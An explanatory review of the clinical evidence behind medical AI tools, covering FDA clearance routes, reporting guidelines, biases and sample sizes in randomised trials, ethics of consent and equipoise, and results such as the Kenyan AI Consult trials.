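US law generally requires a drug company to run trials before it can sell a new drug, but most makers of AI devices face no such requirement. They use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that their device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A device with no predecessor can go through the De Novo route, which requires its own evidence of safety and effectiveness. The strictest route, premarket approval, is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled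 Medical Devices* found that of 691 AI devices the FDA had cleared by 2023, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

A company using 510(k) may still have to test its device, but the test is often a study of stored images, and sometimes there is no clinical test. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that a formal clinical trial was reported for 8.6% of devices, an analysis of past patients for 68.6% and no clinical testing for 22.8%.

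The reasoning behind 510(k) resembles Lord, Irwig and Simes's case for relying on accuracy studies, but their case depends on earlier trials of treatment. Under 510(k), the older device may itself have entered the market because it resembled a still older one, and none of these devices need have been tested for their effect on patient outcomes. Small losses could also add up. If each new device were two percentage points less sensitive than its predecessor, the fifth successor would be ten points less sensitive than the original.

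The route is easier to defend for software that takes a routine measurement than for software that finds new patients to treat.

### The count of 1,357 devices

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much trial evidence this system has produced. Their study, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, appeared in *PLOS Digital Health* in August and covers every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. Twelve had results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial register, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication.

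Only three devices (0.2%) had a trial whose main endpoint was a patient outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate, and in the remaining three it was a process measure such as workflow efficiency. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

The search method probably missed many trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues collected trial numbers from the summaries that companies submit for 510(k) clearance, and not all of those summaries were accessible in full. Companies write these summaries before their devices are cleared, so trials that began later would not be included. The researchers also searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, by device name and outcome, but did not look systematically for unregistered studies.

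The paper's count of 34 trials shows a sign of the problem, because it appears to omit MASAI, a large randomised trial of AI in Swedish breast screening that the paper cites. Transpara, the software used in MASAI, has US clearance, but none of the 34 trials took place solely in one country other than the United States.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* also suggests an undercount. It found at least some prospective data for 53 of 691 devices, while the newer study counted 34 devices in a list about twice as long. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a company can collect data prospectively without registering a trial. Only six of the 691 devices reported a randomised trial.

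In other ways, the count overstates how many devices had the equivalent of a phase 3 trial. The study's own table lists four of the 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective, and most of the studies were observational, so the number is well below 34.

The figure of 34 is therefore best read as a rough minimum for devices with any registered study. The figure of three may also be too low, partly because it leaves out trials that measured deaths or illness only as a secondary endpoint. But even if the true number were ten times as high, about 98% of the devices would still lack a trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes.

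*FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) points out that the other devices are not necessarily unsafe or ineffective. The FDA also receives reports of problems after clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues had no comparison group of devices without AI, so their study cannot show whether AI devices have weaker evidence than other medical technology. They also did not sort the devices by risk, and many may be simple tools for which an accuracy study is enough.

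Abulibdeh and colleagues propose different phases to close the gap. Companies would first test a device on past data from diverse patients. Around the time of clearance, they would run a prospective study of at least 500 people, and after clearance a trial of at least 2,000 that measures patient outcomes. Useful devices would reach patients sooner than under the drug sequence, but hospitals would be using devices before anyone knew whether they helped. The figure of 500 also needs a better justification. Abulibdeh and colleagues defend it partly by noting that most existing trials are smaller, but this shows only that the standard would be demanding.

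### What trial protocols and reports should state

Two guidelines from 2020 set out what researchers running a trial should disclose about the AI. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, the plan written before the trial starts. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) added 15 items to the existing protocol checklist for all trials. CONSORT-AI covers the report of the results. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items to the existing reporting checklist.

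The two lists overlap heavily. A CONSORT-AI report on a trial of the sepsis alert would state which version of the algorithm ran, whether it changed during the trial, which data the software read and what happened when a laboratory value was missing. It would explain what the alert displayed, what training the staff needed and how a flag was supposed to affect treatment. It would also analyse the software's errors, or justify omitting this analysis, and state whether other researchers can access the tool.

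These items give the information that a drug trial report conveys in a few words with the drug's name and dose. Without the version, a reader cannot tell whether the software on sale is the software that researchers tested. Yet the version is one of the items that trial reports most often omit. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, a 2024 review of 65 trials, found that reporting was generally good but that only 20% of trials stated the version.

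The newest trials are little better at reporting the model version. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 reports of 73 trials, nearly all of them testing large language models. Only 17 reports (23%) fully met the version item, and nine (12%) cited CONSORT-AI. A report that named the version but did not say whether it had changed during the trial got only partial credit, so more than 23% may have named the version.

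A report could meet every CONSORT-AI item and still leave out much of what determines a language model's behaviour. Ko and colleagues point out that the guideline has no item for the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user writes anything, or for the settings that control how the model generates text. If two hospitals ran the same version of a model, but one instructed it to recommend a doctor whenever in doubt and the other instructed it to reassure, patients would get different advice. The guideline also doesn't cover systems that keep learning during use, because in 2020 its developers knew of no tangible examples in health care.

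## Bias and sample size in randomised trials of AI

CONSORT-AI covers what researchers should report but not how they should run a trial, and Genin and Grote wrote their critique partly to fill that gap. They accept the case for randomisation but think most of the problems arise after it. In a drug trial, for example, a doctor who knows that a patient is on the placebo may prescribe something else to compensate, which makes the drug look less useful than it is. Drug trials usually prevent this by hiding who got the drug, but this is difficult in a trial of AI alerts because a doctor can normally tell whether there is an alert on her screen.

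### Patients, clinicians or clinics

Researchers testing a sepsis alert could randomise patients, so that each doctor sees the alert for only some of their patients. They could instead randomise doctors or whole clinics.

Randomising only a few doctors works badly, because some doctors get better results than others whatever software they use. Of the seven completed trials that Genin and Grote reviewed, five had between four and eight clinicians. Suppose a trial has three senior and three junior doctors, and researchers randomly choose three of the six to get the software. The seniors cannot split evenly, and there is a one in ten chance that all three end up in the same arm. Experience also affects how doctors respond to advice, as the dermatology study found, so an imbalance could make the software look better or worse than it is.

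Genin and Grote prefer to assign patients to doctors first and then randomise each doctor-patient pair to use the software or not. Researchers can then compare each doctor's results with and without the software. Genin and Grote also want trial reports to describe the experience of the clinicians in each arm, which reports of the early trials seldom did.

The drawback of this scheme is contamination, in which the intervention affects the control group. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* warns that this can happen when one surgeon operates in both arms. A surgeon who has watched software outline the bile duct in 20 operations may look for it differently in the 21st, when the software is off. The review favours randomising surgeons or hospitals instead. One option is a stepped-wedge trial, in which every hospital starts without the software and switches to it at a randomly assigned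 time.

A doctor who has the software for half her patients may also use it differently from one who has it for all of them. Raji and Liu show that the resulting error can be in either direction. If doctors pay more attention to advice the more often they see it, a trial that randomises patients underestimates the effect of full adoption. If doctors have time to answer only a limited number of alerts, the same trial overestimates it, because they receive half as many alerts as they would after a full rollout.

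The error can be large. Suppose that software is right in 90% of cases, and that seeing its advice makes a doctor 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it. Familiarity adds up to 20 points more, in proportion to the share of her recent patients for whom she saw advice. Under full adoption she agrees 30 points more often, and because 90% of the advice is correct, her accuracy rises by 24 points (30 × 0.9 − 30 × 0.1). In a long trial that shows advice for a random half of patients, she gains only half the familiarity, so she agrees 20 points more often when she sees advice, and the measured gain in accuracy is 16 points.

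These invented numbers follow a formula in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026). Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour over time.

Checking the data afterwards may not reveal the problem. In the Wisconsin court trial that Raji and Liu used for their simulation, a single judge saw risk scores for even-numbered cases only. The original researchers tested for carry-over between cases and found no significant evidence of it. But their test reshuffled the order of the cases while keeping the share with scores fixed, so it could not detect an effect of that share.

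Randomising doctors prevents this kind of carry-over, but doctors can still influence each other or compete for the same resources. If an alert sends more patients to intensive care, doctors without the alert may find the beds full. Their patients then do worse, and the alert looks better than it is. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites in such cases, but this leaves fewer units to randomise, so chance imbalances are more likely.

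Even putting the two groups in separate clinics can't fully prevent the control group from using general-purpose AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers AI trials in all fields, lists unsanctioned use of AI by the control group among the main threats. A doctor assigned to ordinary care may have a chatbot on her phone. Researchers can ask about such use or monitor it, but banning it might make the control group unlike the doctors who would adopt the tool being tested.

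### Rivalry and novelty

Doctors in the control group may try harder because they know researchers will compare them with a machine. Genin and Grote call this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. Doctors who have the software may also compete with it, or they may become less careful and rely on it.

Blinding the doctors would spread these reactions evenly across both groups, but it would not make the doctors behave normally, since people tend to work differently when they know they are being watched. A blinded trial could therefore compare its two groups fairly and still predict poorly what happens after the researchers leave.

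Novelty causes a similar problem. In the first weeks, doctors may scrutinise every output of an untested system, or fail to use it well because they do not yet know its weaknesses. Later they may ignore it or rely on it too much. Genin and Grote recommend running trials for longer than a few weeks and tracking how the difference between the groups changes. Longer trials cost more, and the company is more likely to replace the model before they end. Even a long trial cannot include future doctors who train with the software from the start and may never develop the skills of those who tested it.

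Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that measures the change directly. Some clinicians have the software throughout and some never have it. Others start partway through, at times set by chance, and a fourth group starts with it and loses it partway through. On any given day, researchers can then make these comparisons:

- New users against clinicians who have never had the software, for its immediate effect.
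- Long-standing users against new users, for the effect of habit.
- Clinicians who have just lost the software against those who never had it, for any loss or gain of skill.

The total effect on a long-standing user is the immediate effect plus the effect of habit. Suppose an alert leads to eight more correct decisions per 100 patients when doctors first get it, but that gain falls by six through habit. If a trial reported only the final gain of two, readers might conclude that the tool is weak, but it would be better to find out why doctors stopped using it well. If the alert did harm at first and helped later, the hospital should train staff on simulated cases before switching it on.

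The design needs many clinicians because it divides them into many groups. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing reliance on the software, with strong carry-over between decisions, the design needed about 175 clinicians to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising each decision would. With weak carry-over it needed about 3,700, which few medical trials could recruit. If researchers want only the overall effect, a simpler design, in which each clinician has the software either always or never, is more efficient.

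### A trial with sham alerts

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) managed to blind doctors to AI assistance. In *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy*, they randomised patients at a hospital in Sichuan, China, to an examination with polyp-detection software or with a sham system. They worried that doctors who knew the software was on might distort the result, either by becoming more vigilant out of competitiveness or by relaxing and relying on it.

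The sham system put alert boxes on things that only looked like polyps, such as bubbles, faeces and folds in the bowel wall. In both groups the alerts appeared on a second monitor that the examining doctor could not see. A senior colleague watched that monitor and pointed out each alert on the main screen with a laser pointer.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 165 of 484 patients (34%) with the real system and in 132 of 478 (28%) with the sham. The odds ratio was 1.36, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.79, so the true gain could be very small or considerably larger than observed.

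Genin and Grote commend the trial's attention to bias but call the sham counterproductive. The control group did not receive ordinary care, because misleading alerts kept distracting the doctors. If the distraction made them miss adenomas, the trial exaggerated the benefit of the software. The trial also exposed patients to a risk they would not have faced in an ordinary examination, although Wang and colleagues reported no complications.

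The objection is sound in principle, but the distortion may have been modest. The detection rate with the real system was 1.23 times the rate with the sham, close to the ratio of 1.22 in the 44 trials that the European society pooled. If the sham alerts had seriously impaired the control group, we would expect an unusually large gain. The comparison is rough, because the trial took place at one hospital with its own mix of patients. Doctors who knew that many alerts might be fake also had reason to trust the real ones less, and this bias may have offset the distraction.

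Genin and Grote suggest several alternatives:

- A human expert in another room generates the control group's alerts, so that the examining doctor cannot tell whether they come from a person or a machine. This compares software with human help, so a third group without help would be necessary to show whether the software is better than nothing.
- A senior colleague supervises the doctors in the control group. The software then has to beat two doctors working together, which is a severe test.
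- Every patient gets the software, but chance decides whether it gives many alerts or few. All the doctors then expect assistance. The difference between the groups would probably be smaller than the full effect, so the trial would need more patients.

Blinding the doctor may not be worth the trouble. In routine use, doctors will know when polyp-detection software is on, so any lasting change in their vigilance is part of the software's effect. An unblinded trial measures that effect if it runs long enough for the novelty to fade, although it can't prevent doctors in the control group from trying harder to compete with the software. Blinding the people who judge the outcome is easier. A pathologist can decide whether a growth is an adenoma without knowing which group the patient was in.

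### Patients whom the tool rejects

Some patients drop out of the analysis because the software cannot process their data. Genin and Grote give the example of a study of Google's retinal screening system in Thailand. If that study had been a randomised trial, patients from clinics with good lighting and reliable internet would have been over-represented among those with a result. These patients would probably also have been richer.

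Suppose each arm of a trial has 1,000 patients. In each arm, 800 are easy to photograph, and 5% of those lose their sight. The other 200 are hard to photograph, often because their eyes are already diseased, and 20% of those lose their sight. The software has no effect, so 80 patients in each arm lose their sight. If the software rejects the 200 hard-to-photograph patients in its arm and researchers leave them out of the analysis, the rate of sight loss is 5% (40 of 800) in the software arm and 8% (80 of 1,000) in the control arm, so the software appears to have prevented more than a third of cases.

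The remedy is an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they got a result. It measures the effect of offering the tool, including cases where the tool fails, but understates the benefit to patients whose data the tool can read. Genin and Grote therefore recommend reporting it alongside a per-protocol analysis, which covers only those who received the intervention as planned. Researchers must also follow up the patients the tool rejected, who may be the hardest to find again.

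Wang and colleagues used a per-protocol analysis as their main analysis, excluding 24 patients from each arm after randomisation. Including all 48, and assuming doctors found no adenomas in any of them, changes the detection rates only to 32% and 26%.

Clinicians can also depart from the trial's instructions, sometimes more often in one group than in the other. *From Tool to Teammate* randomised 70 physicians to consult AI either before or after forming their own opinion on written cases. Six physicians, all in the group that consulted AI second, did not follow the instructions on at least one case. The researchers kept their data in the analysis. Dropping them would have removed physicians from only that group, perhaps the more hurried or sceptical ones.

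### How many patients a trial needs

Removing bias does not help if a trial is too small to detect the effect. For an outcome that either happens or does not, the approximate number of patients in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions with the outcome in the two arms. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a difference of the stated size.

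Suppose that 2.0% of patients die with ordinary care and 1.5% with the tool, so that the tool prevents a quarter of deaths. The formula gives about 10,800 patients per arm. The trial needs this many because deaths are rare. Even at this size, it would record only about 216 deaths with ordinary care and 162 with the tool, and chance can easily move such totals by 10 or 20.

The formula assumes that each patient provides independent information. If researchers randomise clinicians, this is no longer true, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The intracluster correlation measures this similarity as the share of all variation in outcomes that lies between clinicians. The number of patients has to rise by a factor called the design effect:

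Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intracluster correlation

where m is the number of patients per clinician. With 90 patients each and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1.89, and the trial needs about 20,400 patients per arm. That means recruiting more than 450 clinicians.

Adding patients does not make up for a shortage of clinicians. At a correlation of 0.01, one clinician contributes no more information than 100 independent patients would, however many people she treats. The trial therefore needs more than 108 clinicians in each arm, and a trial that randomised its eight doctors could not detect this effect.

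Randomising clinicians can still require fewer patients, because contamination shrinks the difference between the arms, and halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. In this example, a trial that randomises clinicians needs fewer patients if having clinicians treat patients in both arms would reduce the apparent effect by more than about 30%. Unsanctioned AI use shrinks the difference under either design. If a fifth of the control patients got the full benefit of a similar tool anyway, their death rate would be 1.9%, and a trial that randomised patients would need about 16,400 per arm instead of 10,800.

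Trials of medical AI usually need large samples because the tool works through clinicians' decisions and the outcomes that matter most are often rare. In the first and last rows of the table below, the same tool leads doctors to give the right treatment to 50 more patients in every 1,000, and one in ten of those 50 survives as a result. In the middle row, doctors act on the tool's advice half as often. The figures for trials that randomise clinicians assume 90 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.01.

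| Comparison | Patients per arm, randomising patients | Patients per arm, randomising clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths: 2.0% against 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,400 |
| Deaths: 2.0% against 1.75% | 46,200 | 87,300 |
| Right treatment given: 60% against 65% | 1,470 | 2,770 |

The more often clinicians ignore the tool's advice or do not need it, the larger the trial must be. Halving their response to the tool more than quadruples the required sample size.

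The last row shows why researchers are tempted to measure treatment decisions instead of deaths. The reduction in sample size may be smaller than it appears, because doctors probably differ more in their decisions than in their patients' death rates. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a trial that scored the quality of clinicians' decisions, planned for correlations between 0.1 and 0.4. With a correlation of 0.1 and 90 patients per clinician, the design effect is 9.9, and the trial in the last row would need about 14,500 patients per arm.

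Stricter standards of proof would raise all these figures. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a false-positive risk of 0.5% for new causal claims, rather than 5%. The basic example would then need about 18,300 patients per arm. A trial that large seems hard to justify for a tool whose main risk is that it does nothing, but reasonable if a mistaken result would lead thousands of hospitals to change their care.

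A small trial that finds no significant difference in deaths is therefore weak evidence about whether the tool works. Genin and Grote want researchers in every trial to establish whether and how the software changed diagnoses and treatment, by comparing decisions in the two arms and observing how staff work. If death rates and decisions are both similar across the arms, the problem is probably how the tool reaches clinicians. If the decisions changed but the death rates did not, either the trial was too small or the new decisions were no better than the old ones.

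### Real uncertainty between the arms

Grote (2021), in *Randomised controlled trials in medical AI*, examines the ethics of these trials in terms of clinical equipoise, informed consent and fairness. Clinical equipoise is the condition that makes it acceptable to assign a patient's care at random. The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman defined it as honest disagreement among expert clinicians about which option is better. A doctor may still prefer one option, as long as informed colleagues do not all share that preference.

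Equipoise can remain even when a tool is highly accurate, because an accurate tool may not help patients and may even harm them. Equipoise also depends on the outcome being measured. Few experts would deny that polyp-detection software usually raises the adenoma detection rate, but three guideline panels disagreed about whether its benefits justify its burdens. The case for randomising patients in a trial that counts cancers is therefore good, but the case for enrolling thousands more in a trial that counts only adenomas is weaker.

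The choice of comparison matters too. Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, consulted 14 experts about a trial of software that screens young people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist's oversight. Most who answered thought equipoise raised much the same issues as in other medical trials. The panel strongly agreed that researchers must first compare the tool with an ophthalmologist's care. But some of these young people would not otherwise see an ophthalmologist, so their alternative is no screening. Experts could be unsure whether the software matches a specialist and still be confident that it is better than no screening.

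One panellist asked whether researchers may just observe how many children with a positive result go on to see a specialist, or must make appointments for those who do not. Making the appointments protects the children but changes the result, because the trial then measures screening combined with follow-up by a research team, and most clinics will not have such a team.

Checking for bias can also require a much larger trial. Nichol and colleagues recommend that researchers plan subgroup analyses in advance and decide what difference in performance would require changes to the tool. In the example above, a group that made up a fifth of the patients would contribute about 2,160 people per arm, far too few to detect the same fall in deaths. Enrolling 10,800 people from that group in each arm would take 54,000 patients per arm if the group's share stayed the same. Researchers could instead recruit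 more heavily from the group, or only check that the software is as accurate for its members as for other patients.

### Consent when clinicians are randomised

When researchers randomise clinicians, both the clinicians and their patients take part in the experiment, which raises the question of who must consent. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the physicians gave informed consent before randomisation, and no patients took part because the cases were on paper.

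A patient cannot easily opt out of an alert that her doctor has for everybody. She could refuse to let researchers use her records, but that would not change her care. Asking each patient for consent can also bias the trial. If doctors know which arm they are in when they invite patients, those with the software may invite different people from those without it. An ethics board might waive individual consent. The study of Epic's second sepsis model had such a waiver, but it only analysed existing records, so it is a weak precedent for a trial that decides which patients' doctors receive warnings.

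Doctors and nurses also have interests to protect, because a trial may record their mistakes and their employer may want them to join. Making the trial voluntary protects them better, but if those who distrust AI decline, the result will apply mainly to enthusiasts. The hospital may then overestimate how often the rest of its staff would follow the AI's advice.

The ethical rules for these cases are not settled. Binik, Weijer and colleagues (2011), in *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?*, asked whether equipoise applies to cluster trials well before the current wave of medical AI. More recently, *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials* drew on the experience of investigators who had run trials of AI eye screening, including the first such randomised trial funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The investigators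 agreed that the usual principles of research ethics apply to AI, but were unsure how to apply them to consent, the fair selection of participants and the balance of benefit and risk.

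## What completed randomised trials have found

Until recently, researchers had run few randomised trials of medical AI. *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care* (Plana, Shung and colleagues, 2022) found only 41, although developers had produced many medical algorithms. Most of the trials did not fully follow reporting guidelines and included few people from minority groups. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) found 86 published between January 2018 and November 2023. It counted only trials in which the software influenced the care of real patients.

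### What the trials measured

The table groups the 86 trials by their main endpoint. A favourable result means that the AI group did significantly better than the control group. In five non-inferiority trials, it means that the AI group did no worse than the control group by more than a set margin.

| Main endpoint | Trials | Favourable result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic yield or performance | 46 | 35 (76%) | Share of bowel examinations that find an adenoma |
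| Care management | 18 | 17 (94%) | Time a patient's blood glucose stays within the target range |
| Patient behaviour and symptoms | 15 | 12 (80%) | Pain after surgery |
| Clinical decision-making | 7 | 6 (86%) | Number of talks about serious illness between oncologists and patients |
| All | 86 | 70 (81%) | |

Most of these endpoints are surrogates. A few trials measured outcomes that patients notice themselves, such as pain, and others found benefits that had little to do with accuracy. In one trial of eye screening, patients who got the software's result immediately were more likely to attend their referral than patients who waited for a clinician to grade the images.

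The trials covered a narrow part of medicine. Of the 86 trials, 37 were in gastroenterology. All 37 tested software that reads video, and four research groups or companies ran 24 of them. Across all the trials, 63% took place at a single centre, so they can't show how much a tool's effect varies between hospitals. The median number of patients analysed was 359. In the 52 trials that measured time, the software made the work faster in 18 and slower in 13.

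Many more studies are on the way. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to search the US trial register and found 8,532 AI-related studies by the end of April 2026. About 30.5% (roughly 2,600) were randomised, another 38% were validating software on past data, and 21% were running it silently. The median study planned for or enrolled 193 people. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a two-arm trial of that size would have a good chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to about 6.5%, but not a smaller, more realistic fall.

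These counts are approximate. Ear, nose and throat medicine came out as the largest specialty, with 1,994 studies against 1,295 in oncology. Rokach attributes this to the large number of AI systems that work with endoscopes, but the language models may also have misclassified some studies. The number of registered studies also doesn't show what they found.

Newer reviews report results similar to those in older ones. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* (2026) summarises a review of 39 trials, of which 77% favoured the AI tool and 59% took place at a single centre. Only about eight had a low overall risk of bias. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026) covers 54 randomised trials. One tested text messages that encouraged 168 adults with diabetes and depression to walk more. Participants who got messages tailored to them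 by an algorithm increased their daily steps by 19%, compared with 1.6% for those who got random messages and 3.9% for the control group. The comparison with random messages shows that the gain came from the algorithm's choices and not from the messages alone, although step counts are only a surrogate for health.

### Why so many results are favourable

The 81% success rate may overstate the share of medical AI tools that work. Han and colleagues think publication bias is likely, meaning that favourable results reach journals more often. Suppose 60 of 100 trials have favourable results. If researchers publish 90% of those and 30% of the others, readers see 54 successes and 12 failures, a success rate of 82% instead of 60%.

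Nobody knows how large this effect is for medical AI. Trial registers can help estimate it because they list studies before the results are known. In the count of 1,357 US-authorised devices, only about a third of the registered trials had a peer-reviewed publication, although some of the others may still have been running.

A trial's chance of success also depends on its endpoint. A trial of polyp-detection software that counts polyps, for example, has a good chance of success. In Han and colleagues' review, half of the 16 trials that failed on their main endpoint reported a significant improvement on a secondary one. Some of those improvements may be real, but a trial that tests many endpoints will probably find a significant improvement on one of them by chance.

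A trial with 23,745 participants in six English primary care clinics used software to identify people at high risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, so that the clinics could offer them a test. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (2025), doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation or a related condition in 5.63% of the high-risk people in the screening group and 4.93% in the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among those who took the test, the rate was 9.41%, nearly double the control rate. But people who accept a test may differ from people who decline it, so the second comparison is no longer between randomised groups. The review nevertheless concludes that AI "consistently" improved diagnostic rates in trials of this kind.

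### The first study of AI Consult

Two studies of the same tool in Kenya found a clear gain on one endpoint and a smaller, uncertain gain on another. Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most patients without a doctor present. In January 2025 Penda gave some of these officers AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check their work.

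AI Consult runs inside the electronic record. Whenever a clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the software sends what she has written to the model. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which she can open or ignore. A red alert appears as a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before continuing, but she can still keep her decision.

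*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on the tool's rollout in 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. The team came mainly from Penda and OpenAI. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Penda randomly assigned the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. After some resigned, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. The paper reports 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579.

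The error rates come from a much smaller sample of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to review the notes without knowing that the study concerned an AI tool. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment on five-point scales, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main period of the study, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

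The result is strong evidence that the tool improved the notes and moderate evidence that it improved care. Random assignment and blinded raters rule out many other explanations, but the raters saw only the written record. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who asked the right questions but did not record the answers could look worse than one who did both. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, and their agreement was only modestly better than chance (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement).

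The tool's effect depended heavily on how Penda introduced it. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. The rate was about the same in the other group, for whom the tool ran silently without showing its alerts. Penda then appointed colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at about 40% without it. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in the first month, a difference that chance could explain, and 13% lower afterwards.

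Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. In follow-up calls after eight days, 3.8% of them said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of treatment here. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they had hoped for.

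### The trial that counted treatment failures

A second team, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, then ran a trial with an outcome closer to patients' health. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

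The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51), and analysed 9,347 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a harmful prescription. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

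Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), a slight difference in favour of ordinary care. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio instead favoured AI Consult, at 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The most likely reason is that the two arms drew different proportions of their patients from each clinic, because the researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 23% of patients in the AI arm but only 9% in the control arm, while Pipeline contributed 2% of the AI arm and 13% of the control arm. If patients at clinics such as Zimmerman were more likely to have a treatment failure whatever tools the clinician had, the AI arm would start at a disadvantage.

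That can reverse a result, as in this table of invented numbers. The tool reduces failures by a quarter in both clinics, yet the AI arm has more failures in total.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with many failures | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 60 of 2,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with few failures | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 75 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

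Adjustment corrects for this by comparing patients mainly within the same clinic. It also stops a few busy clinicians from dominating the result, which matters because the raw difference is only eight patients. The adjusted figure is the better estimate and was the planned analysis, but a result that changes direction with adjustment deserves more caution. At Kawangware, for example, the control arm had only 24 patients, so we can learn almost nothing from the trial about what ordinary care would have achieved there. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls the estimates for small clinics towards the overall average.

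The confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of treatment failure to an 8% increase. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. An effect that large now looks unlikely, as does a large increase. The results are compatible with both no effect and a reduction of a fifth, which would be well worth having for a tool that costs four US cents per patient. In absolute terms, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

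### Why better notes did not clearly help patients

The expert panel also read the notes from 2,000 visits and rated those from the AI arm higher, with 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and 1.71 times for the treatment plan. As in the first study, some of this gain may come from better-written notes, since clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into them. The more specific measures of care did not improve. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI arm and 46% in the control arm got correct antibiotic treatment, a difference that chance could explain in such a small group. However, clinicians with the tool spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics.

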